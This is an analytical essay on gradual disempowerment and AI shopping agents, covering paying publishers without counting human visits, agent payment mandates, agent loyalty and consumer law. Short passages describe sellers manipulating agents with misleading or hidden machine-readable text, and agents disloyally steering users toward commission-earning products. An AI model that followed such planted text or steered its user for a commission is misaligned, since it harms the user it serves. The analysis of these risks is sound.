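Davidson's objection does not address a problem that would remain even if agents were aligned. Suppose 1,000 people each have a perfectly faithful agent, and each would gain £15 from a buying guide that costs £10,000 to produce. They would all be better off if each paid £10. But if the guide is free to read, each agent can save its user £10 by reading it without paying, so none will pay and the guide will close. Chan's model of the web gives a more general version of this result.

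The agents could solve the problem by agreeing to share the cost, and they may be better at reaching such agreements than people. But even an agent that represents its user perfectly may be unable to make the other 999 pay. Davidson's objection is therefore more convincing about choosing products than about funding the information agents use to choose them.

### Waiting for the problem to appear

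Davidson also argues that people can deal with gradual disempowerment as it emerges. They would have years to study it, perhaps with help from much better AI, whereas a coup may be over before anyone can respond. He would therefore leave most of the work on the problem until later.

Kulveit answered similar arguments in an earlier essay, "Gradual Disempowerment, Shell Games and Flinches" (2025). He complained that people often dismiss the problem in one part of society by assuming that another part will stay healthy. They say that if wages disappear, the state will redistribute income, and that if the state stops responding to citizens, rich citizens or a strong culture will force it to respond. He compared this to a shell game, in which the ball is always under a different cup. He also thought that some people who understood the argument flinched from it and turned to a more familiar problem.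 He was wary of leaving everything to future AI.

*How to Count AIs* (2026) gives an example of the reasoning he had in mind. It proposes a special kind of company, the A-corp, to make AI agents legally accountable, and considers the objection that this would hasten human disempowerment. It answers that the returns from automation will go somewhere, governments can redistribute them, and people will still be able to vote and regulate AI.

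This answer could be correct. Relying on one institution to repair the damage from another is reasonable if the first institution works, and many countries already redistribute a lot of income. But the answer assumes that governments will keep responding to voters after they stop needing workers, which Kulveit and colleagues doubt. Calling the answer a shell game doesn't settle the matter either. Both sides need evidence about how well governments would keep responding to voters under those conditions.

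The case for waiting is mixed for web markets. In Peyronnet's model, open content can hold up well for a while and then shrink quickly, which is a reason to act early. However, much of the damage would be reversible, so mistakes with buying guides are more tolerable than mistakes with the right to vote. For example, if money for testing washing machines returned, somebody could start testing them again within a year.

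Neither side has changed its view much. Davidson tried to make the strongest version of the argument and found it more convincing than he had expected. He still guessed that everyone losing power despite well-aligned AI was about a tenth as likely as either extreme concentration of power or a catastrophe caused by misaligned AI.

Duvenaud is much more pessimistic, and puts the chance that humanity loses much of what it values by 2100 at 70% to 80%. He told Wiblin that owning the AI might not protect people, and compared them to English aristocrats who owned the land before the Industrial Revolution but gained little from the new industries. But he called this one of the fuzzier parts of the story and admitted that people might keep a small share of the income forever. Both his figure and Davidson's are personal judgements rather than model results.

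### What the web can and cannot test

The web is a useful place to test the argument because many of the relevant quantities are measurable. Publishers know how many people visit and how much each visit earns. Sites such as free buying guides and Wikipedia depend on attention to different degrees, and AI features often reach countries at different times. Researchers can compare these sites and countries, as Khosravi and Yoganarasimhan did with Wikipedia's language editions. A comparison group for a whole economy would be much harder to find.

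The web can test only part of the argument. It offers evidence about what happens when a system needs less human attention, but very little about whether several failing systems would make each other worse. Most web users today still have wages and votes, so a healthy web would not show that markets would serve people who had neither. Governments could also keep serving people even if the web stopped doing so.

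Kulveit and colleagues propose watching measures such as how much AI systems spend without human supervision and how much widely consumed content they produce. These would show how far delegation has gone. They wouldn't show whether it has hurt anyone, since unsupervised agents might be buying exactly what their users want. Comparisons like these would be more informative:

| What to compare | Evidence for the argument | Evidence against it |
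|---|---|---|
| Products that agents usually choose and products that people still choose | Users become less satisfied with the products agents choose, especially with qualities that agents ignore | Users are as satisfied as before, or more so |
| Guides funded by advertising and guides funded by donations or taxes | The advertising-funded guides get worse as visits fall, while the others don't | Advertising-funded guides stay as good despite losing visits |
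| Manufacturers' budgets before and after agents spread | Money moves from improving products to testing descriptions on AI models | Manufacturers use agents' requests to find and fix what users dislike |
| What users do when an agent serves them badly | They stay because leaving would cost them too much | They switch, and the agent's provider loses business |

Suppose agents come to place 40% of orders for printers but only 5% of orders for sofas. The share of buyers who, after a month, would choose the same product again falls from 80% to 74% for printers and from 75% to 73% for sofas. Satisfaction has fallen by 4 percentage points more for printers than for sofas.

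That would be some evidence for the argument, but printers might have become worse for another reason, such as more expensive ink. The case would be stronger if satisfaction fell most among people who had used agents, and if it fell for running costs and ease of repair but not for price and ratings, which agents already weigh heavily. Researchers would also need to account for differences between people who use agents and people who don't or, better still, assign agents to shoppers at random.

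A randomized trial could show whether agents choose well from existing products, but a few thousand shoppers are too few to change what manufacturers do. To learn whether manufacturers would make worse products after years of selling to agents, researchers would need to follow whole markets.

They would also have to find out whether people could take their influence back. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026) points out that people routinely delegate decisions while keeping ways to change the objectives and rules, and that dependence on AI need not lead to disempowerment. It counts disempowerment as permanent only if people have also lost every realistic means of regaining influence. Someone who has let an agent do her shopping for ten years can still compare washing machines herself if shops keep pages that people can read. If the shops publish only for agents, she will need an agent's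 help to find out what else she could have bought.

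## Paying for content without counting human visits

Companies and economists have proposed several ways to pay for content that don't depend on human visits. Each should be judged on whether it replaces the income that publishers lose when agents do the reading, and on whether it still shows what people value.

### A price for each request

Cloudflare began testing pay per crawl in July 2025. A site's owner sets one price per request for the whole site and chooses whether to allow each AI crawler in free, charge it or block it. If a crawler's request includes an offer to pay, the site sends the page. Otherwise it returns a standard web response, "402 Payment Required", with the price. Cloudflare handles the payment.

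Charging AI companies per request could replace a publisher's income if they agree to pay, but the number of requests is a poor guide to what people value. Suppose a reviewer charges 0.5p each time an agent opens its list of washing machine prices or its five-year reliability test. Each user's agent opens the list ten times to check for changes, and opens the test once. The list therefore earns ten times as much as the test, even though users would gladly pay 1p each for the list and 20p each for the test.

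| | Price list | Reliability test |
|---|---:|---:|
| Requests | 10,000 | 1,000 |
| Reviewer's income | £50 | £5 |
| What it is worth to users | £10 | £200 |

The reviewer gets £55, which may be enough to keep the site going. But the price list earns ten times as much as the test, although users value the list a twentieth as much. If she goes by income, she will spend next year's budget on the price list rather than on testing.

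If AI companies paid for each request, they would have a reason to reopen pages less often. But the reliability test would earn even less if a company paid for it once and reused it in every answer. In *Making AI search smarter*, a post on Cloudflare's blog, Conroy calls crawling "a crude measure of value" and estimates that over half of the crawling by well-behaved bots goes to pages that haven't changed. Many requests also aren't made on behalf of a reader. According to Cloudflare's *Content Independence Day, one year on* (2026), 52% of requests from crawlers with a known purpose were for AI training in June 2026, up from 22% in spring 2025.

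### Keeping agents away from advertisements

Cloudflare has also made it easier for sites to block agents. Since 15 September 2026, its default settings for new sites have blocked training crawlers and agents on pages with advertisements, while allowing search crawlers. Lacsina reports in *Millions of websites could start blocking AI bots today* that the defaults also apply to existing free customers who had not chosen their own settings. Any site owner can change these settings.

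In *Your site, your rules*, Lee and Becker explain that Cloudflare takes an advertisement as a sign that the owner wanted a person to see the page, so on pages with ads "we treat human attention as the end goal". Search stays open because it is the most likely to send people back to the site.

Many crawlers collect pages for both search and training. Lee and Becker said in July that Cloudflare would treat these crawlers under the strictest setting that applied to them, so a site that refused training would also have blocked Google's main crawler. On the day the defaults took effect, Cloudflare's *Have it both ways* (2026) announced new controls and an "Accountable" designation, under a model shared with Apple, Google and Microsoft, so that sites can refuse training and still appear in search.

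Where blocking agents works, page views still measure human interest. But blocking brings in no new money unless some of the agents' users visit the page themselves. It also requires recognising agents, and Cloudflare's free controls mostly failed to do that in Wang and colleagues' tests.

### Tolls and delegation fees

Hasan argues that a publisher should charge agents instead of blocking them. Take a guide with 1.2 million views a year, which would earn £12,000 at 1p a view if every visitor were human. If agents make 20% of the views, the price falls to 0.8p, as before. The reviewer has three options:

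- If she does nothing, she earns £9,600.
- If she blocks agents and half of their users come in person, she has 1.08 million views at 0.8p, or £8,640, minus the cost of blocking.
- If she charges agents a toll, she earns £9,600 plus the toll.

The toll does best, but Hasan's assumptions make this almost inevitable. Under them, a site that blocks agents must still sell its views at the market's average price, so blocking can never do better than doing nothing. If the reviewer could prove to advertisers that all her readers were people, blocking would earn her up to £10,800. The toll would then have to bring in at least 0.5p per agent visit, after costs, to match that.

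Hasan also assumes that the toll drives no agents away. An agent's developer will pay at most the difference between the guide's value to it and that of the next best source. If an answer based on this guide is worth 3p and one based on a rival's is worth 2.7p, the toll can't exceed 0.3p. Hasan's example is an agent that needs the methods section of a particular paper in *Nature*, which has no substitute, whereas a washing machine guide usually has several. This distinction fits evidence Peyronnet cites that AI search engines get worse on specialised subjects, but not in general knowledge, when major publishers opt out.

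Hasan also proposes a fee on delegated visits. The condition for the best level of delegation implies a fee equal to what advertisers would have paid for a human view, minus the agent provider's profit. In the earlier example, the fee is 2p − 0.5p = 1.5p, which would cut delegation from 60% of visits to the best level, 30%.

The fee would not fully compensate publishers even if they received all of it. For every 100 visits, 30 would still go to agents, so publishers would lose 60p in advertising revenue, while the fee would raise 45p. The fee would also be the same for every page, so it would not show which pages helped anyone.

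### Paying when an answer uses the content

Several companies now want to pay for using content instead of for access to it. Cloudflare is testing a version with the AI search company Ceramic, which pays publishers when their pages appear in its search results. Conroy says publishers will also see the queries that led to their pages, the passages shown and their average rank. This information restores some of what they lose when people stop visiting.

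However, a page can appear in search results without helping anyone. Conroy expects agents to search dozens of times to answer one question. If an agent runs 40 searches about washing machines and a guide appears in 30 of them, the guide earns 30 payments from one person's question. Under another arrangement in Cloudflare's trials, agents using You.com can buy individual pieces of premium content when they need them. This is closer to a purchase, although the agent decides what is worth buying.

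Publishers also sign licensing deals directly with AI companies. Cloudflare counted more than 50 major agreements in a year, according to IT Brief New Zealand. A fixed annual payment can replace income, but by itself it provides no information about individual articles.

*Paying for Information, Not for Clicks* (Mobius, Braghieri and colleagues, 2026) describes a marketplace that Microsoft announced in February 2026 with partners including the Associated Press and Condé Nast. The marketplace is meant to pay publishers for "delivered value", based on reports of how AI services use their content, but the announcement did not specify how to calculate that value. Mobius and colleagues, several of whom work at Microsoft, propose a method.

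### Paying for single statements

The method pays for statements instead of articles. A language model divides each article into short statements called lego blocks. A news block records an event, such as a vote or an attack. A commentary block records an opinion, a reaction or some context. The software links each commentary block to the event it concerns, because a statement like "This decision was a mistake" is unclear on its own.

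The software then merges blocks from different publishers that make the same claim, and records who published the claim and when. To answer a question, an AI model reads the merged blocks instead of the articles and cites the ones it uses. The marketplace divides the payment for that answer among the publishers of the cited blocks.

Mobius and colleagues compare three ways of dividing the payment among publishers. Suppose an answer uses two blocks of information of equal value. The first is a washing machine's noise level, which publisher A measured and B repeated. The second is that the pump is hard to replace, which only C reported.

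| Publisher | Equal split of each block | Whole block to the first publisher | Payment for completing the answer |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| A, who measured the noise | 25% | 50% | 17% |
| B, who repeated the figure | 25% | 0% | 17% |
| C, the only source on repairs | 50% | 50% | 67% |

The payments in the last column come from adding the publishers in a random order and paying whichever one completes the answer. C completes it in four of the six possible orders, because no other publisher can replace it, and A and B complete it in one each.

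All three rules follow from one model of a reader who goes through the sources and gains satisfaction only from facts she hasn't yet seen. After seeing a fraction *x* of the facts, her satisfaction is:

*u*(*x*) = *x*^*α*

Each publisher earns the increase in the reader's satisfaction when she reaches its article. If *α* is 1, every new fact is worth the same. A random reading order then gives the equal split, and reading in order of publication gives the whole payment to whoever published first. As *α* grows, an incomplete answer is worth less to her, and with a random order the payments approach those in the last column. Choosing a rule therefore means deciding how much speed and completeness are worth.

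The researchers tested the rules on 1,974 answers to search queries about the war between the United States and Iran, all from one hour on 28 June 2026. They classed 137 of the 1,375 publishers as premium, meaning established outlets that do a lot of their own reporting.

| Result | Equal split | First publisher | Completing the answer |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Premium publishers' share of payments | 42% | 46–50% | 50% |
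| Share going to the top 50 publishers | 50% | 69% | 64% |
| Publishers with a cited block who earn nothing | 0% | 35% | 12% |

Copying accounts for much of the difference. On average, 35 publishers carried each cited news block, but fewer than six carried each commentary block. When 35 publishers split a block's value equally, the one that broke the story gets less than 3%. The equal split favours opinion over reporting because publishers copy opinion less.

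Paying the first publisher corrects this, but it requires reliable publication times. Only a third of premium publishers' pages had an exact time, and many others had only a date, which the system stored as midnight. One specialised site rose from 95th place under the equal split to fourth, and Mobius and colleagues suspect that it rose only because its recorded times sorted early. A publisher could gain the same advantage by backdating its pages. The rule could also reward publishers for publishing claims before checking them, because the index records who made a claim without recording whether it is true.

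Paying for completeness has a different weakness. A publisher can seem indispensable by wording a common fact so oddly that the software fails to match it with other publishers' versions.

The choice of rule made almost no difference when the researchers looked only at the articles retrieved for each question. Within those small sets, 86% of cited blocks seemed to have a single publisher, compared with 27% in the full index. Mobius and colleagues conclude that a fair marketplace needs the full index. But premium publishers got about 54% of the payments when only the retrieved articles were used, more than under any of the three rules with the full index. The publishers with the most bargaining power may therefore prefer a system that doesn't identify who copied whom.

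An AI company has a reason to build the index anyway, since merging repeated facts cut the text its model had to process by 54%. The proposal gives no figure for the money to be divided, so it can't show whether anyone's income would recover. It is also doubtful that the proposal shows what people value, because the experiment gave every query the same value. An answer that someone barely glanced at counted as much as one that settled a £500 purchase.

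### Chan's four remedies

Chan proposes four remedies for the loss of income and measurement: visitor-replacement royalties, audited provenance, human-information audits and compensation for keystone topics. Readers must partly infer which purpose each remedy serves.

The royalties seem to be mainly about income. If AI answers replace a quarter of the visits to a guide that earned £12,000, the royalty would be £3,000. This requires an estimate of how many people would have visited. To get one, an assistant could withhold its answer from a small random group and count their visits, much as Agarwal and Sen did by hiding Google's summaries. Those visits would also show which guides people stayed to read.

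Audited provenance would presumably establish which source supplied a fact, and so help royalties reach the right publisher, but it wouldn't show whether readers cared about the fact.

Human-information audits seem like the most direct replacement for lost clicks. One version might ask people to compare sources. If 400 people read two guides and 60% preferred the first, the standard error would be about 2.4 percentage points, so the preference would almost certainly not be due to chance. But recruiting 400 people for every obscure page would cost too much.

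Payments for keystone topics probably support subjects that much other content depends on. For example, dozens of guides might rely on one laboratory's noise tests, even though few people visit the laboratory's site. The payments would restore income where visits never reflected the full value of the work. Someone would still have to choose the topics, and publishers would lobby to have theirs included.

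### Which counts agents can inflate

| Scheme | What it counts | Who pays | Who sees the data | Can agents inflate the count? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cloudflare's default on pages with advertisements | Visits, with known agents blocked | Advertisers | The publisher | Only if they pass as people |
| Pay per crawl, or Hasan's toll | Requests or visits by software | AI companies | The publisher and any payment service | Yes, by reopening pages |
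| Hasan's delegation fee | Delegated visits | Users or agents' providers | Whoever collects the fee | Yes, but their users or providers pay more |
| Ceramic's payments | Appearances in search results | Ceramic | Ceramic and the publisher | Yes, by searching repeatedly |
| Microsoft's marketplace | "Delivered value" | AI services that use the content | The marketplace, with reports to publishers | Depends on how Microsoft defines value |
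| Statement-level payment | Statements cited in answers | AI companies | The marketplace; publishers could inspect their own blocks | Yes, by asking more questions |
| Chan's royalties | Visits that AI answers replaced | Probably AI companies | Depends on who does the estimate | Not easily, if a trial with people sets the amount |

A marketplace could easily limit some of this inflation by dividing one fixed payment among publishers for each user request, however many searches the agent runs. A woman who asks for a quiet washing machine would then add the same amount to the pool whether her agent opened five pages or 500. But a dishonest publisher could still create thousands of accounts and use them to ask questions that only its own pages answer. If the marketplace instead paid publishers a share of each user's subscription, each fake account would cost more than it brought in. This would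 not work for free assistants, which have no subscriptions to share.

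## Keeping an agent's purchases tied to its user

Paying publishers for their work doesn't connect what an agent buys to what its user wants. Suppose a shop receives an order for a washing machine from an agent. The shop, the manufacturer or the user might want to establish four things about it:

1. A real person exists behind the agent.
2. That person authorised this purchase.
3. The agent works for that person and nobody else.
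4. The machine is what that person wanted.

A thief with a stolen card is a real person, but the card's owner didn't authorise the purchase. A user may authorise a purchase that her agent proposed because the agent's provider earns a commission on it, and a loyal agent can still misunderstand what she wants. Software can use digital signatures to check that a real person is involved and that the user authorised the purchase, but producers who want to learn from orders depend mostly on the agent having understood her.

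### Proving that a person exists

A personhood credential is digital proof that its holder is a real person, and that the issuer has given her only one. It doesn't reveal who she is. Shahidi and colleagues give the example of the World Foundation, which scans people's irises to check that each is unique. One common design works like this:

1. The issuer checks that she is a person and has no credential yet, then puts a signed credential on her phone.
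2. When a website asks for proof, her phone shows that it holds a valid credential without revealing the credential itself. Cryptographers call this a zero-knowledge proof.
3. Her phone also computes a pseudonym from the credential and the site's address. It is always the same on that site, so she can't pose as a thousand people, but it is different everywhere else, so sites can't use it to combine their records of her.

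This would make it harder for a dishonest publisher to create thousands of accounts and use them to ask questions that only its own pages answer. Ordinary log-ins give less protection, because someone banned from a platform can open another account. But a person can lend her credential to an agent, which might then open 500 pages. A site could count her only once, but it wouldn't know whether she had read any of them.

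Signed requests identify the agent instead of the person. The company that runs the agent publishes one key and keeps a matching key secret. The agent signs each request with the secret key, and the website checks the signature with the public one. According to *Protocol Deep Dive*, Visa's Trusted Agent Protocol, launched in October 2025, uses these signatures. They let a shop tell Meta's Muse from a scraper that pretends to be it, but they don't show what Muse's user asked for.

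### A signed mandate, step by step

Google's Agent Payments Protocol, or AP2, deals mainly with authorisation. Today's payment systems assume that a person clicks "buy", and AP2 replaces the click with mandates, which are signed records of what the user approved. A Checkout Mandate covers the order and a Payment Mandate covers the payment. *A Formal Analysis of Agent Payment Protocols* (2026) sets out what happens when the user is present:

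1. She tells the agent what she wants. The agent searches the shop's catalogue, picks a machine and asks the shop to create a checkout, which lists the item and the price.
2. The agent looks up her payment methods and selects one.
3. The agent sends the order and payment details to a "trusted surface", which shows them to her and collects her approval. The payments company Eco explains that no AI agent runs this screen.
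4. The agent sends the signed Payment Mandate to a credential provider, such as a digital wallet, and gets back a token with limits on its use.
5. The agent sends the token and the signed Checkout Mandate to the shop. The shop checks that the order matches the one it created, and its payment processor takes the money.
6. The processor and the shop issue receipts, which either side can use in a dispute.

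Each mandate contains a hash, a short code computed from the contents of the checkout. If someone changed the price from £420 to £480 after she approved it, the hash would no longer match.

AP2 also has a mode for purchases made while the user is away. She approves a set of limits in advance, called an open mandate, and the agent later completes a closed mandate for a particular order within those limits. *Beyond the Mandate* (2026), a security analysis of AP2, notes that the signature can come from either the user's credential or a key held by a trusted agent provider. If it comes from the provider's key, the shop has to trust the provider's word that she approved.

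OpenAI launched a simpler arrangement, ChatGPT Wallet, on 13 November 2026. According to Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI wants ChatGPT Wallet to be ‘safe and easy to use’*, the user adds a card once. Before each purchase, she reviews the items, the total and the card, then approves with a check such as Face ID. The card network issues a token with its own number, security code and expiry date, so neither the agent nor the shop sees her real card details.

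| | AP2, user present | AP2, user away | ChatGPT Wallet |
|---|---|---|---|
| What she approves | One order and its payment | Limits on a later order | One order and its payment |
| What the shop needs | Software that creates and checks mandates | The same | Its existing card system, if it lets the agent in |
| Evidence afterwards | Signed mandates and receipts | The same, plus her limits | A record of what she approved |

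OpenAI's *Introducing ChatGPT Wallet* (2026) presents compatibility with shops' existing systems as an advantage, and this compatibility should help the wallet spread faster than a protocol that shops must install. OpenAI expects that users will eventually hand over purchases completely, within limits on spending, categories or time periods. The wallet would then work much like AP2's second mode.

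### A valid mandate for a poor choice

Suppose the user authorises her agent to buy any washing machine that costs under £500, fits a 60 cm gap and can arrive by Friday, and then goes away. Three machines fit the gap and can arrive in time.

| Machine | Price | What it is worth to her | Her gain | Within the mandate? |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---|
| A | £490 | £500 | £10 | Yes |
| B | £420 | £600 | £180 | Yes |
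| C | £505 | £720 | £215 | No |

If the agent buys A because the shop listed it first, the user is £170 worse off than with B, even though every signature is valid and the shop has done nothing wrong. The mandate also rules out C, which she would have preferred to either. Her being present might not help, because if the agent shows her only A, she may approve it since it meets all her conditions.

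*Beyond the Mandate* and other security research treat the mandates as evidence of authorisation. *Whispers of Wealth* (2026), which attacks AP2 with misleading instructions, points out that correct signatures don't make the information behind a mandate trustworthy. A seller that misleads the agent in the first step can still get a valid order. The signed record may then help the seller, because it shows that the user agreed.

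### Agents that work only for their users

The position paper *Build Agent Advocates, Not Platform Agents* (Kapoor, Kolt and Lazar, 2025) defines a platform agent as one that a platform company controls and designs to serve the company's interests. An agent advocate acts only for its user, as a lawyer acts for a client.

"Build Agent Advocates, Not Platform Agents" predicts that, without intervention, agents controlled by platforms will prevail over "agent advocates", which are controlled by their users. Large platforms already have users, data about how those users work, and billions invested in AI that they need to earn back. To make agent advocates viable, the paper proposes public access to computing power and to AI models that platforms don't own, open standards that let agents work with any service, and regulation that stops platforms from shutting out competitors.

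An advocate could run on the user's own device or in an encrypted private cloud, which would keep her data away from the platform. But it would still have its model's defaults, so even a loyal advocate could buy machine A because of position bias.

Platform agents also have advantages. Shahidi and colleagues, who call them "bowling-shoe" agents because the venue supplies them, note that they are easier to set up and can use data an outside agent can't see. A shop's own agent might know which machines customers return most often. The user has to weigh this better information against the risk that the shop will steer her.

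Kapoor and colleagues suggest using agent advocates to browse platforms and pass on what is useful to the user without the targeted advertising. This could add to publishers' loss of advertising income.

The law could also require loyalty from agents that companies run. Van Loo argues in *Consumer Agents*, a 2026 law review article, that American lawmakers of the 1930s strengthened outside help for workers and investors, through unions and stockbrokers, but left consumers to deal with sellers alone. He proposes removing the barriers that keep helpful agents out, then holding some of them to a higher standard, such as a fiduciary duty to put the client's interests ahead of their own.

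Such a duty would go further than a ban on deception. Suppose a provider earns £20 when its agent picks machine A. The agent can truthfully tell the user that A meets all her conditions, so it may not have deceived her, but it has been disloyal if it chose A over B to earn the commission. Van Loo argues for a higher standard because people may trust agents too much or be unable to judge how well they perform.

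One order would rarely prove that a commission swayed an agent, since the agent might have chosen the same option anyway. A regulator could instead run the same 1,000 requests with and without the commission. If the agent picked that option 40% of the time with the commission and 25% without it, the gap would be 15 percentage points with a standard error of about 2, far too large to be due to chance. The test would require access to the agent and its commercial terms, which providers may not offer voluntarily.

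### Shops that keep outside agents away

An agent loyal to its user can't compare products from online stores that block it. Van Loo describes businesses using lawsuits and technical barriers against earlier tools, including Block Party, an app that helped people block harassers on Twitter. It shut down after Twitter ended the app's free access.

The main American case about shopping agents is between Amazon and Perplexity, whose Comet browser has an assistant that can shop. In March 2026 a judge barred the assistant from customers' Amazon accounts. The Ninth Circuit, a federal appeals court, set that order aside on 4 August. Rijo (2026), in *Amazon loses injunction blocking Perplexity's AI shopping agent*, explains that the decision depended on who "accesses" Amazon's computers under anti-hacking law. Comet runs on the shopper's own computer. It sends screenshots to Perplexity's servers,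 which return instructions but never connect to Amazon. The court therefore held that the shopper, not Perplexity, accesses Amazon.

MediaPost's *Appeals Court Sides Against Amazon, Lifts Perplexity Ban* (2026) reports that the court also thought the ban "would impair consumer choice". But the court ruled only on a preliminary order, and its reasoning may not protect an agent that runs on its provider's servers and connects to the shop from there. Amazon can still enforce its terms of service.

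Amazon has since turned to those terms. Constantin (2026), in *Amazon blocks Muse and takes Perplexity back to court*, describes an amended complaint against Perplexity and a pop-up telling Muse's users that an unauthorised agent violates conditions they have accepted. Amazon gives several reasons for blocking Muse:

- Muse doesn't identify itself while it browses.
- Muse appears to capture and store customers' log-in details. Meta says that Muse can use passwords without seeing them.
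- Agents bypass Amazon's personalised pages, so they show people products that ignore their purchase history.
- Businesses should be able to decide whether to take part, as restaurants do with delivery apps.

In November, United Airlines banned AI agents from booking flights, saying that they pose security risks and could break federal rules (CBS News, *United Airlines bans AI agents from booking flights on behalf of travelers*).

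Perplexity has argued that Amazon wants to promote its own AI tools and "bombard" shoppers with advertisements, according to Law360. Amazon sells advertising and is building its own shopping agents, so it has commercial reasons to keep rivals out, but its security complaints may still be valid. Signed requests and payment tokens could address many of them, and a retailer that still blocked agents with these safeguards would find it harder to justify the decision on security grounds.

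An honest agent that signs its requests is easy to block, though, and developers have little reason to identify their agents if doing so gets them excluded. They would have more reason if identified agents had a right of access, and Van Loo notes that some laws already require dominant businesses to share data with outside helpers.

Shops can also give agents partial access. PYMNTS's *AI Agents Knock. Retailers Decide How Wide to Open the Door* (2026) reports that QVC lets agents complete purchases, while Tapestry sells through Google's AI tools but keeps agents out of its own checkout. When a shopper picks a Walmart product in Google's Gemini, Walmart's assistant takes over the basket. This lets Walmart keep much of the information about the purchase, but the user finishes the purchase without an independent agent.

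Shutting agents out of a shop can cost their users money. If Amazon sells a machine for £420 and the next cheapest shop charges £460, even a perfectly loyal agent that can't see Amazon's price may cost its user £40. For now, people can finish the purchase themselves. PYMNTS reports that 59.7% of the latest AI-assisted purchases ended on Amazon's own website.

### How consumer law treats agents

Consumer law in the United States, the European Union and the United Kingdom mostly applies general rules that lawmakers wrote with human shoppers in mind. The companies that build and use an agent have legal duties, but the agent itself has none.

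An agent's purchases may bind its user. Nearly every American state has adopted the Uniform Electronic Transactions Act, under which electronic agents can form a contract even if nobody reviewed their actions. In the EU and the UK, the user can usually cancel an online purchase within 14 days of delivery without giving a reason. American federal law has no such general right, so she depends on the shop's policy. American credit card holders can dispute a charge for defective goods, and Van Loo points out that the card company must then investigate. But machine A works well and is only worse for her than B.

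False descriptions are illegal in the US, the EU and the UK, but the legal tests are written around human consumers. Dickinson (2025) explains in *Consumer Rights and Algorithms* that American law bans material misrepresentations likely to mislead a reasonable consumer. Under EU law, the test is whether a practice would deceive an average consumer who is "reasonably well-informed and reasonably observant". The UK's Digital Markets, Competition and Consumers Act 2024 also uses an average-consumer test.

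If a seller hides a false claim about a product's noise level in text that only software reads, the claim can change what a shopper's agent buys without the shopper ever seeing it. A court could reasonably treat the shopper as misled through her agent, but it would have to decide how observant an average agent is.

Existing rules also cover some conflicts of interest. American guidelines require influencers to disclose payments from brands, and an agent that earns a commission is in a similar position. The EU's Digital Services Act bans platform interfaces that deceive or manipulate users. These rules help if the user reads the disclosure or a regulator notices the manipulation, but they require less than the loyalty that Van Loo proposes.

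Data protection law could make it easier for users to switch agents. The EU's General Data Protection Regulation lets people obtain a copy of their data and take it elsewhere. The UK has kept this right, and California has a similar one. A user could move her purchase history to a new agent, but the European right generally doesn't cover conclusions a company has drawn about her. The new agent might therefore receive the record that she bought three quiet appliances, but not the old agent's conclusion that she cares about noise.

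### Finding out what the user wants

Users usually give their agents wishes, which the agents have to turn into conditions that software can check. Sun gives the example of a user who wants a light laptop with a long battery life. The user's agent might look for one that weighs under 1.2 kg and runs for at least 16 hours. Those conditions would rule out a 1.25 kg laptop that runs for 22 hours, which the user might prefer.

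Asking a user about trade-offs is better than asking only about limits. If she says she would pay £40 more for a washing machine she could repair, her agent can treat a repairable machine at £505 as if it cost £465 and choose it over an ordinary one at £480. People often can't answer such questions in advance, so an agent can look for patterns in their choices and check those patterns. Shahidi and colleagues imagine a home-buying agent that notices its user keeps favouring houses with large windows near parks and infers that the user might want light and green space.

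To decide whether a question is worth the user's time, an agent can estimate its average benefit:

benefit of asking = chance that the answer changes the choice × gain from the better choice

Suppose a question takes 10p worth of the user's time and has a 10% chance of changing the choice. If a better washing machine would be worth £50 more to her, asking is worth £5 on average. If a better toothpaste would be worth 20p more, asking is worth only 2p, so the agent shouldn't ask. The agent has to estimate these numbers, and if it estimates them badly, it will ask about the wrong things.

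Most of the effects measured so far come from simulations. In Visa's test, models that uncovered more requirements did better. This supports asking shoppers what they need, but it doesn't show how much real shoppers would gain.

Conditions in a standard format could also help producers. Suppose 1,000 users want a repairable machine less than 50 cm wide, and nobody makes one. They all buy something else, so sales figures don't show the demand. If their agents passed the conditions on, a manufacturer could see 1,000 requests that no product met.

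Users might not want to share everything. Sun expects platforms to try to infer more about a user from her agent's requests. AP2's mandates use a format that lets the holder reveal some signed details and withhold others, so in principle a user could disclose the width of the gap and keep her budget private.

A month after buying a washing machine, an agent could also check whether it chose well by asking its user if she would choose the same one again, and why. Returns alone miss small mistakes, because few people will send back a machine over a £20 regret. They also come too early to reveal high running costs. A provider that publishes figures on how many of its users regret their purchases has a reason to choose flattering questions, so outsiders would need to check the figures.

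Shahidi and colleagues expect strong demand for independent tests of agents, along with attempts to game them. Sun suggests tests in which the simulated user has known preferences but leaves out or changes some of them halfway through, and in which some sellers manipulate their product data. A test could then measure the share of the possible gain that an agent achieves. In the example of the three machines, an agent that buys A gets the user £10 of the £180 available within her mandate, or 6%, but it would get full marks on a test that checked only whether the machine met her conditions.

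### Privacy, exclusion and unread approvals

Sun warns that an agent that combines its user's history across platforms creates serious privacy risks. Signed mandates add a record of what she authorised, and some personhood systems also require a scan of her body. Storing her preferences on her own device would reduce the risks, but without a backup she could lose them if she lost the device.

Credentials also exclude people who have no passport or smartphone, or who refuse an iris scan. ChatGPT Wallet began with adults who had an expensive subscription and an eligible American card. If shops learned only from verified users, they would miss everyone else, whose tastes and budgets may differ. Having several issuers, offering in-person checks, and keeping shop pages open to people without credentials would reduce this problem, but each could give fraudsters another way in.

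People stop reading approval requests if software asks too often. Suppose an agent makes 180 small purchases and 20 large ones a year, and 5% of each are poor choices. The nine poor small purchases cost the user £3 each and the poor large one costs her £60, a total of £87. If the agent asks her to approve every purchase and she properly reads one request in ten, she avoids £8.70 of those losses on average. If it asks only about the large purchases and she properly reads 80% of the requests, she avoids £48 on average.

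Going by these numbers, which are only illustrative, a check on every purchase, as in ChatGPT Wallet, may protect people better against theft than against poor choices. A fingerprint proves that she was there, but a tap on "approve" usually doesn't reveal a preference. Her answer would reveal one if the agent showed her two alternatives and the main difference between them, such as paying £60 more for a machine she can repair.
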